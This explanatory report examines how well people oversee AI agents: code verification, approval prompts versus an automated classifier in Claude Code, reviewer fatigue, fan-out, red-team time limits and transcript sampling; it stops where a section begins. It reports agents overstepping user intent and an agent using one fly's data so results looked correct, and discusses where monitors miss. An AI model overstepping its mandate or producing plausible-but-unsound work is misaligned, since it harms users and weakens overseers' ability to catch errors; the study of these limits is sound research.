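AI systems can save people the work of producing something but leave them to check it. Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure the work of checking in an experiment with 60 people and three Python tasks. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, they compared programming without AI to three ways of using the same language model: suggestions within the code, a chat window and structured prompts. People who used AI had a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code.

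Fan and colleagues also calculated a "verification load" for each person from failures, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switching. Stress and fatigue rose as people went from task to task, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise. This suggests that checking an AI system's work can tire people even when the system makes the job easier overall.

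A high verification load may not always be a bad sign. Pauses count towards it, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who caught silent defects spent more of their time not typing. A person who stops to think about an edge case may get a higher score for doing the job well. Fan and colleagues also tested people in a single session, with only a small follow-up the next day, so they could not measure how fatigue builds up over weeks of reviewing.

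*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased workload when people had to understand existing code, regardless of the code's size or the programmer's experience. According to the paper, this is because people with an AI assistant still have to understand the code, and also have to compare what the assistant tells them with their own understanding. People who knew the programming language better read code more efficiently without AI, but their knowledge did not reduce the extra work that the assistant created.

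The two experiments may have found different effects on workload because their tasks differed. An assistant that writes code removes a large part of a programmer's job, which can save more effort than checking the code takes, whereas one that explains code leaves the reader with nearly all of the original work. Reviewing an agent's finished work is closer to the second case, because the reviewer has to understand code they didn't write. A summary from the agent adds one more thing to verify, although a good one can also help the reviewer decide where to start.

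Being responsible for an AI system's work adds to the load of checking it. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one person described having to go through results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it". The same person felt pressure to do more work because AI had made more possible. If employers expect more output for that reason, the time people save on writing code may not be available for checking it.

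### Reviews outside the laboratory

Field studies can show how people check agents' work when they have other things to do, but they cannot easily measure how much people miss. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers. Most had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the group may not represent the wider industry.

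The developers did much of their oversight before there was any finished work to review. They set limits for the agent and worked out a plan with it in advance, watched it as it ran, and reviewed the results afterwards. The Python experiment mainly tested how well people review results, so it may underestimate what they can achieve when they can also prevent errors. But limits and plans help only with problems that someone has foreseen.

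Developers found code written by agents difficult to review and adopted shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. A participant in the experiment had reasoned the same way: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is sensible when they have several projects and too little time, provided that the tests cover whatever could do serious harm.

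The interviews cannot measure how often these shortcuts fail, because people can describe a decision to skip a check but may never learn about the defects they missed. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced organisations and expect less experienced people to have more trouble.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe what a more careful review can find. They did their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

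When they examined how the agent had reached its answer, they found that it had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers were right, and even a perfectly attentive person who checked only those numbers would have found nothing wrong. But the agent's method could give a badly wrong answer with a different set of flies.

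The laboratory's lead researcher also described a quick check for another task, in which an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they move together, something has gone wrong.

This check takes seconds and would catch many large errors, but some errors would leave the plot looking normal. For example, the programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. A reviewer who relied on the plot would miss this error despite choosing a relevant test and reading it correctly, as did the programmer who tested a cancelled charge when the defect was in the refunds.

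These cases come from scientists whose job was to study agents' mistakes, so they had more reason than most people to look beyond a plausible result. The cases also include only problems that somebody noticed. The two field studies are not fully independent, because Passi worked on both.

Passi and Singh illustrate how long a full review can take with a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words per minute, a person would need about half an hour to read them once, without stopping to check anything. Someone who gave the agents ten such questions a day would have five hours of reading.

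## What happens when one person must approve hundreds of actions?

An approval request takes far less time to read than a full transcript, but a single session can produce hundreds of requests.

### What the user sees

In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user before running most commands, but not before listing or searching files. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the request to run a program's tests shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test), and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about similar commands, approve it and switch to automatic approval, or refuse.

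Three of these four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce later requests. For a command like this one, "don't ask again" saves a rule that covers future sessions in the same project. Users who are tired of requests can therefore prevent many later ones with a single answer.

Reading a command closely doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. If the script is harmful, a person who approves the command hasn't overlooked anything on the screen. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analysed. In 80 reports the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge, so a few reports involved both. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*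 (2026) finds that most approval requests in existing products show only a raw command on one line.

The agent's description could also sway the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic hides the agent's descriptions and explanations from the automated classifier that can replace the user, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A human reviewer who reads the description doesn't have this protection.

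### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The classifier is an AI model that checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look harmful or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode and announced in August 2026 that it would become the default on most plans. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers.

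Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

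| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports that testers stopped 143 dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 937. Of these, 800 were stopped only by the classifier and 6 only by testers, which means that both stopped the other 137. Testers stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people may tend to miss the same commands as the classifier. This comparison is rough because testers caught only six of the commands that the classifier allowed.

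The testers may have been less careful than people are with their own work, because they had no code or data to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. Some of them may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls them "professional testers", and a chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them "paid developers", but neither describes their experience. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual, though that extra care may have gone mostly into the code.

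Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this test, so nobody can calculate how well the testers told dangerous commands from safe ones. People who rejected 13.6% of all requests at random would have caught just as many dangerous commands. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code users reject requests in general, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, but that test used different material and the company has since changed the classifier.

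The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Even if the decline is real, testers may not have become worse at recognising danger. If they had rejected 3% of safe commands early on and 0.5% later, for example, their d′ would be 0.93 at both points. Only their criterion for rejecting a command would have become stricter, as the prevalence effect predicts. False-alarm rates at each stage would show whether their criterion shifted in this way.

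### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product that it compares with manual review, and it benefits if people let agents work for longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode finish about 25% more code changes. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, but they depend heavily on the choice of commands, and "clearly dangerous" commands favor a classifier with written rules against destructive actions.

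The classifier did less well on harder cases. In the earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

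Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who switches out of auto mode to check each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Such work gives more chances to do serious harm in either mode.

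People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven and let 94.1% of the necessary actions run. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 requests, or about 8 seconds per request.

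Those figures give a d′ of about 1.8. Yan's participants had an easier job because the requests described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's test had one dangerous command per session. The formula for the best cut-off implies that reviewers with a d′ of 1.8 who were trying to minimize errors would catch only about 10% of problems if 1 request in 50 were dangerous. The testers' 13.6% therefore doesn't prove that they were unusually careless, though most employers would want a higher rate.

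### Does a 97% approval rate show carelessness?

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and suggests that many of them click by reflex. But most requests are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Imagine two reviewers who each answer 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

| | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate |
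|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer D | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Reviewer E | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

Reviewers D and E have identical approval rates, even though D is excellent and E is nearly useless. An organisation can tell them apart only if it knows which commands were dangerous.

Anthropic's earlier post gave an approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% might mean that people have become less careful, or that the agent now makes fewer bad requests. Neither post explains how the company calculated these rates.

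Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests that they read some requests closely. But they also have more reasons to reject a plan than a single command. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Users should reject a sound plan if they don't want the feature, but they rarely need to reject a safe command within a plan they have agreed to. The difference between the 39% and 3% rejection rates therefore can't measure how much attention people pay to each kind of request.

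The survey provides more direct evidence, although it relies on self-reports. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve at least one kind this way (61% compared with 67%). These careful reviewers may see the code as the product and the requests as an interruption, but a command that copies customer data to another server can leave no trace in the code.

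Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Most of the difference remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions quickly may run into more problems, so the survey can't show that awareness makes people careless. Approving a harmless kind of action without close review can also be a sensible way to save time.

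Approval rates also leave out the requests users have turned off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A dangerous command in such a session may run before anyone has a chance to notice it.

### Getting used to being asked

Psychologists use the term habituation for people's tendency to respond less to something that keeps happening without consequences. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to security warnings as the warnings were repeated. Approval requests seem especially likely to cause habituation because a request to delete a database looks much like a request to run a test, and almost every request should be approved.

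A user can get used to both how a request looks and the answer it needs. Changing a warning's colour or layout might deal with the first, since people may look again at something unfamiliar, but it gives them no new reason to expect danger. A user who sees 50 safe commands in 50 different designs still learns that the commands are safe. Changing the appearance of only the risky requests would be more informative, but something would first have to identify them.

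Clinicians have a similar problem, known as alert or alarm fatigue, with alerts from medical software and equipment. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about these alerts to propose tracking whether overseers disagree with an agent less often over time or as its work becomes more complex. A clinician can sometimes ignore an alarm and keep working, but an agent that needs permission usually stops until the user answers, and saying yes is the fastest way to let it continue.

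*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also argues that people may keep clicking "allow" out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Their clicks are therefore poor evidence that they want the software to decide the same way in future. A tool that learned from these clicks could turn a tired user's lapses into standing permissions.

People who receive fewer requests do not necessarily check each one more carefully. In Yan's study, some participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then faced 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were shown, compared with 40% among participants who had to decide on every action.

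This difference arises partly because the strictest people had chosen "never", so they saw no requests of that kind. But even with the automatic refusals included, 60% of the out-of-bounds actions went ahead. Perhaps people who had told the assistant to ask felt that it was behaving properly when it asked. The experiment was too short to show how fewer requests would affect someone who has been answering them all day.

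### Thirty-six seconds per request

Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each makes 20 requests an hour. If software handles nine out of ten, a person still receives 100 an hour, or one every 36 seconds. That proportion is realistic, since Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a human. But the remaining requests are the difficult ones. Eight seconds were enough to review a plain sentence about a lounge pass, but a reviewer may have to open a script before approving a command that runs it.

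Even 36 seconds is too optimistic, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and each takes exactly t seconds to answer, queueing theory gives the average time a request waits before the reviewer gets to it:

Wait = λt² / (2(1 − λt))

With 100 requests an hour, λ is 100/3,600, and the results are:

| Time spent on each request | Share of the hour spent reviewing | Average wait |
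|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 56% | 13 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 83% | 75 seconds |
| 35 seconds | 97% | 10 minutes |

A reviewer who takes 35 seconds per request can in theory keep up, but the agents spend much of their time waiting. Real waits would be somewhat shorter, because an agent waiting for an answer can't send another request. Spending five seconds less on each request makes the queue much shorter, and colleagues will notice that much sooner than they notice a dangerous command the reviewer missed.

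Reid and colleagues call the general problem oversight saturation. They recommend that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause some of them or add reviewers. If a proper review takes two minutes, 100 requests an hour would create 200 minutes of work, enough to require at least four reviewers with little time for breaks.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

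Robotics researchers have asked the same question about operators who control several robots. They call the answer fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits Olsen and Goodrich with the measure and gives it as:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. A robot that can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of ten, because the operator can deal with nine others in the meantime. *FleetScape* (2026), which applies the idea to drones, divides the average interval between interactions by the interaction time. This gives the same answer if the interval includes the interaction.

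In the example above, each agent needs a person twice an hour. If each answer takes 36 seconds, the neglect time is 1,764 seconds and the fan-out is 1,800/36, or 50. If each answer takes two minutes, the fan-out falls to 15. If the agents sent all 20 of their hourly requests to the person, the fan-out would be 5 even at 36 seconds per answer. People may reach their limit with fewer agents than the formula suggests. In a simulated search task by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots declined after about eight, though the researchers expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

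The formula treats interaction time as independent of neglect time, which is unlikely for coding agents. In planning its experiment, *FleetScape* allowed five seconds for a pilot to grasp a drone's situation before taking manual control. A coding agent that has worked alone for half an hour may have changed dozens of files, and the reviewer has to find out what it did before judging the next action it proposes. If catching up adds a tenth of the agent's working time to the 36 seconds, the interaction time in the example rises to about 212 seconds and the fan-out drops from 50 to 9.

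Longer independent runs then add very little to fan-out. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. With a fixed interaction time, nine times the neglect time would raise the fan-out from 50 to 442. With catch-up time included, it would rise only from 9 to just under 11, and even longer runs could not push it past 11. The one-tenth figure is invented, but any catch-up time that grows in proportion to the agent's work limits fan-out in this way. The Nuro engineer mostly keeps three or four sessions open at once.

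Fan-out also relies on averages, which don't show when several agents need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots doing one of its tasks would occupy an operator 31% of the time, and warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that need the same person's input at once, one of them to find out which time zone defines a business day. An agent that asks something it could have worked out itself may delay another that can't continue without a person.

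Neglect time is also hard to measure for an agent. An operator may be able to see that a robot has stopped or hit a wall, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can keep producing plausible code without asking for help. Its neglect time ended when it made the mistake, yet the work that followed would look like a long period of successful independent work in the records. Estimates of neglect time based on how often agents ask for help will therefore be too high when agents don't recognise that they need it.

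Even an accurate fan-out figure measures only how many machines a person can keep working, not how good the person's decisions are. By the formula, someone who approved every request in two seconds without reading it could supervise 900 agents.

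## What do red teams miss when their hours are short?

A person answering approval requests judges actions that an agent proposes, but a red-teamer also has to elicit the behaviour they judge, which takes attention before there is anything to notice. In a typical session, the red-teamer thinks of an approach, follows the conversation, decides whether each reply counts as a failure and writes down what happened.

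Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, ran red-teaming sessions with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Some Koreans look down on these universities, and the testers had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to express prejudice against people like themselves. The chatbot and a form were side by side on the screen. For each attempt, the testers saved the conversation, rated how harmful it was, named the stereotype, explained their rating and marked the decisive passages. Most also kept a page of suggested approaches open in another window.

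The testers made 82 attempts, averaging 6.7 exchanges each. That is about 550 exchanges in just under 15 hours of combined testing, or one every 97 seconds. In that time, a tester had to write a message, wait for the reply, read it and plan the next one. The testing hours also included time spent on the form. A tester who is already planning the next message may read a reply only to see whether the current approach is working.

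Kim's testers also judged their own attempts, rating 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. Someone who has spent ten minutes on an attempt may want to rate it as successful.

Other exercises have different people do the attacking and the judging. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people try to make a language model break the rules of a safety policy. Two other people then rated each conversation, and a third gave a further judgement if the first two disagreed widely. The raters could read without having to think of what to type next. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They report that automated systems mostly give attacking and judging to separate AI agents, while people often do both.

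### A different failure on the screen

A tester who has been told to cause one kind of failure can easily miss another. For example, if a chatbot quotes the operator's confidential instructions while refusing a request, the tester may record only another refusal.

Similarly, two-thirds of the radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a breast mass on the same scan. None of the red-teaming studies discussed here tested for this mistake directly, by planting an unrelated failure in the replies and counting how many testers reported it. Red-teamers might do better than radiologists, since a tester who is stuck has a reason to study each reply for any sign of weakness. They might do worse, because they have to keep the conversation going.

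Weidinger and colleagues gave each tester one rule to make the model break. After the conversation, they asked the tester whether the model had broken that rule or any other, which gave testers a reason to look back for failures they had not been trying to cause. But the two raters judged only whether the model had broken the assigned rule. The record of any other broken rule therefore depended mainly on the testers, who had more to do than the raters.

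Spotting some failures depends more on knowledge than on attention. In conversations about hate speech, raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for other raters. A longer session would not necessarily have closed that gap. The figures don't show which raters were right.

An automated judge can also miss some failures. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of red-teaming instructions and had another AI model score the replies from 1 to 10. The scoring rules reserve a 1 for refusals and replies irrelevant to the attacker's task, so a refusal that quoted confidential instructions would probably score 1, however much it revealed.

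The same experiment tested whether narrower instructions produce fewer harmful replies. When the instructions named a broad area of harm, 18.3% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 16.1% when they named a smaller area and 17.3% when they also gave a specific example. Broad instructions worked best for physical harm and loss of autonomy, while the most specific ones worked best for psychological harm. So narrowing the instructions had no consistent effect on how many failures of the requested kind an attacker found. The experiment had no human testers, and it didn't measure how many other failures went unnoticed.

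Letting testers choose what to try does not guarantee broad coverage either. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from their own exercise with those from two that had more open-ended instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each exercise into 20 topics. The most common topics differed between exercises, but the top three in each made up 52% of Anthropic's conversations, 43% of DEF CON's and 56% of their own.

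The researchers also sorted conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of these were about advice and recommendations, compared with at most about 1% of the conversations in any of the three exercises. Advice may be common there simply because people often ask for it, but a red team that spends nearly all its time on crime, hate speech and stolen passwords will learn little about how a model fails at everyday tasks.

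### How much can a tester keep in mind?

An instruction can steer testers towards neglected areas, but they have to remember it while they work. In *STAR*, an instruction could set up to five things: the rule to break, how hostile to be, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's own choosing and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five to limit the cognitive load on testers. For the same reason, they described each group by race, gender or both, and left out combinations with age, religion, disability or sexual orientation.

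The testers' workload therefore limited which failures the exercise could find. The number five was a judgement about what people could manage, not a measured threshold. The researchers also had a statistical reason to limit the groups, because each additional combination needs enough conversations of its own. They suggest that specialists may do better if they treat detailed instructions as a starting point, because strict instructions can stop them from using their expertise.

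Kim and colleagues measured how demanding their testers found the work. After the session, the testers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on workload, using a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 8.40 | 1.47 |
| Mental demand | 7.00 | 1.62 |
| Frustration | 5.75 | 2.45 |
| Temporal demand (feeling rushed) | 5.45 | 2.52 |

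The 20 participants reported high effort, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of it came from red-teaming itself. Filling in the form or reading insults aimed at their own background may have been tiring. Many other studies score the questionnaire from 0 to 100, so their results are hard to compare directly with these. The scores also reflect only how the work felt and don't measure how many failures the participants overlooked.

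The score for temporal demand is close to the middle of the scale, yet 14 of the 20 testers said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed that they couldn't continue. Perhaps they felt cut off more than rushed. An organisation that only asks its testers whether they felt under pressure could therefore miss that they had run out of time.

Most testers struggled at the start of the session, with stalled conversations and failed prompts, and improved markedly after their first success. If a company cut such a session from 45 minutes to 30, it would probably lose more than a third of the successful attempts, because it would lose the final 15 minutes, when testers had already learned what to do.

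Longer sessions have drawbacks too. The testers' distress rose sharply during the task, and Kim and colleagues recommended follow-up support for five of them. One tester stopped ten minutes early. Several sessions with breaks may be better than one long session for this kind of work, although the researchers did not compare the two.

### From thirty minutes to two weeks

Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red-teamers allowed anything from 30 minutes to two weeks. The shortest time was in a 2022 Anthropic exercise, in which crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly. Half an hour is enough to try the first few ideas that come to mind. With hundreds of people, the exercise could also cover many subjects, but each person began without knowing what the others had learned. Twenty people with half an hour each have the same total time as one person with ten hours, but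 they are less likely to find a failure that takes several discoveries, each building on the last.

In a 2026 exercise, security professionals had ten hours to test computer systems. They were instructed to put severe weaknesses first, move on if they couldn't find any, and note minor ones along the way. That is enough time to follow a promising lead from one part of a system to another, but testers may still have to abandon a slow one, as the instructions sensibly encouraged.

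The two-week allocation comes from a study of AI agents by Shapira and colleagues, which had fewer than 100 testers. In two weeks, a tester can come back to an agent days later and see what it has done with an earlier instruction, which isn't possible in half an hour. But a small group can't try as many subjects as hundreds of crowdworkers can, and even two weeks is too short to reveal a problem that builds up over months.

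Some exercises also limit the length of messages or conversations. Feffer and colleagues describe one by Meta that capped each message at 30 words, and others that gave no points for attempts with too many turns. In Kim's study, attempts ran from 1 to 26 exchanges. With a limit of ten, testers would have missed any failure that appeared only later. The limit would also have discouraged them from asking about odd remarks, since each question would use up an exchange. Weidinger and colleagues avoided some of this pressure by letting testers decide when to stop and paying them for their time.

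### Fewer discoveries each hour

Testers usually find the easy failures first, so discoveries become rarer even when many failures remain. Imagine a model with 30 different failures. In any given hour, a tester has a 50% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones, a 10% chance of finding each of the ten harder ones and a 1% chance of finding each of the ten hardest. On average, the search would go as follows:

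| Hours of testing | Easy failures found | Harder failures found | Hardest failures found | New failures found in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 0.08 |

By the end of the first day, the tester finds a new failure less than once an hour, but almost 14 of the 30 failures remain, including nine of the hardest. A manager might mistake the low rate for a sign that the search is nearly complete. Hard-to-find failures can still be harmful. One that takes a tester 100 hours to find could occur every day in a product with millions of users.

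Testers' habits can make this worse. In Kim's study, the most popular approach appeared in 37 of the 82 attempts, and one person used it in five of their eight attacks, changing only the details. Reusing an approach that works is a good way to collect successes, but 52 successful attempts may reveal far fewer than 52 different weaknesses.

### When a session finds nothing

A session that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a certain failure appears in a share p of attempts, and a tester who has it on the screen notices it with probability q. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts produce no report of it is:

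(1 − pq)ⁿ

Kim's testers made about four attempts each and 82 in total. If the failure appears in 5% of attempts, the chances of no report are:

| | 4 attempts | 82 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tester always notices it | 81% | 1.5% |
| Tester notices it half the time | 90% | 13% |

If a tester who notices half of what appears finds nothing in one session, someone who thought it 50% likely that the model had this failure should still think it about 47% likely. Eighty-two attempts are much more informative, but inattention still raises the chance of missing the failure altogether from 1.5% to 13%.

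Even 13% is optimistic if testers keep reusing one approach, because their attempts aren't independent. The instructions may also call for conversations in which the failure never appears. Testers who talk to a chatbot only about university rankings could make thousands of attempts without learning whether it leaks medical records. Feffer and colleagues therefore argue that a low failure count reflects the instructions as well as the model, and that red teams should publish, or at least describe, their instructions along with the results.

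### The time before a release

A release date limits the time for repairing failures as well as the time for finding them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and that product teams develop the repairs.

Suppose a red team has ten working days. It needs one day to learn how the system works and one to write its report. The developers then need two days for repairs, and the red team needs one more to test them. That leaves five days to search for flaws. If the company shortens the schedule to seven days, only two are left for the search, so a 30% cut removes 60% of the search time.

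The team could save a day by not testing the repairs, but then nobody would know whether they worked. It could also start earlier, on an unfinished version of the system, but developers may change that version before release. A clean result for the old version would be little evidence that later additions are safe.

### Can automation turn weeks into hours?

Software might help red teams use limited time better. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, claim that an AI agent made by their security company, Dreadnode, reduces weeks of red-teaming to hours. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects and runs the attacks, scores the replies and prepares a report. In a case study on Llama Scout, a model Meta released in 2025, the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the tester wrote no code.

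Dheekonda and colleagues measured how many hours the job took with the agent, but they had no team do it by hand to check the figure of weeks. They acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choices with those of expert testers, and that a full assessment would take days. Still, the agent plausibly saves a lot of time, because testers would otherwise have to write and adjust programs before they could test anything.

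The reported success rate of about 85% overstates how often the model failed. It matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks, but the paper classes only 401 attacks as full successes and 20 as partial ones, or 62% in total. If each finding comes from one attack, the remaining 152 findings must come from attacks that the model refused. The paper lists the same number of findings as low severity.

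A person has to review such results, which also takes attention. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can overstate the severity of a reply or score partial compliance as full success, and their tool lets people correct the scores. Someone who checked all 573 findings within the three hours would have had about 19 seconds for each. At two minutes each, the checking would take about 19 hours. In the case study, the same AI model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so a mistaken standard for what counts as harmful could have affected both.

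Microsoft's experience supports part of the claim. By October 2024, its red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that fully manual testing had become impractical because there were more products and a wider range of risks to test. The team built its own software to automate some of the work, which they say helped it find important weaknesses faster and cover more risks.

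Microsoft's red team calls the human element of red-teaming crucial. People have to work out what could go wrong in the setting where a product will be used, since a model that summarises patient records can do more harm than the same model helping with fiction. The team also investigates harms that have no standard test. In one case, it examined whether a new model could persuade people to fall for scams. In another operation, it combined several weaknesses in different parts of a system, using manually written prompts.

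Dreadnode's agent had less of this work to do because its 68 goals came from existing lists of harmful and biased content. Dheekonda and colleagues agree that people should decide what to test and how to interpret the findings. Dheekonda also worked on Microsoft's paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

Automation therefore seems most useful for running many variations of a test that someone has already thought of. This could give testers more time to read replies closely and follow up anything strange. But if the company then gives them ten times as many findings to check, they may have less time for each reply than before. An automated judge could also check every reply for failures unrelated to the test, if someone asks it to look for them and has time to check its findings.

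## What do evaluators overlook in large records of AI behaviour?

An automated attack can leave a red team with hundreds of findings to check, each with a transcript. Evaluators, who measure what a model can do and how it behaves, may have thousands of transcripts. If a company runs an agent 1,000 times and each transcript has 20,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 1,390 hours, or 35 working weeks, to read them all without stopping to check anything.

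Evaluators therefore have to read a sample. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 transcripts contain a problem, and an evaluator reads 50 at random. The chance of opening at least one of the five is about 23%. If the evaluator notices only half of the problems in the transcripts they open, the chance of catching one is about 12%. When k transcripts contain a problem, and an evaluator reads a share f of all transcripts and notices a share q of the problems in them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

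1 − (1 − fq)ᵏ

With five problems among 1,000 transcripts, the results are:

| Transcripts read | Reading time | Chance of opening a problem | Chance of catching one, if the reader notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69 hours | 23% | 12% |
| 200 | 278 hours | 67% | 41% |
| 450 | 625 hours | 95% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 1,389 hours | 100% | 97% |

An evaluator who reads twice as fast but notices half as much gains nothing, because the formula multiplies f by q. Someone who reads everything but notices only half of the problems will miss an average of 2.5 of the five.

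### Reading only part of a transcript

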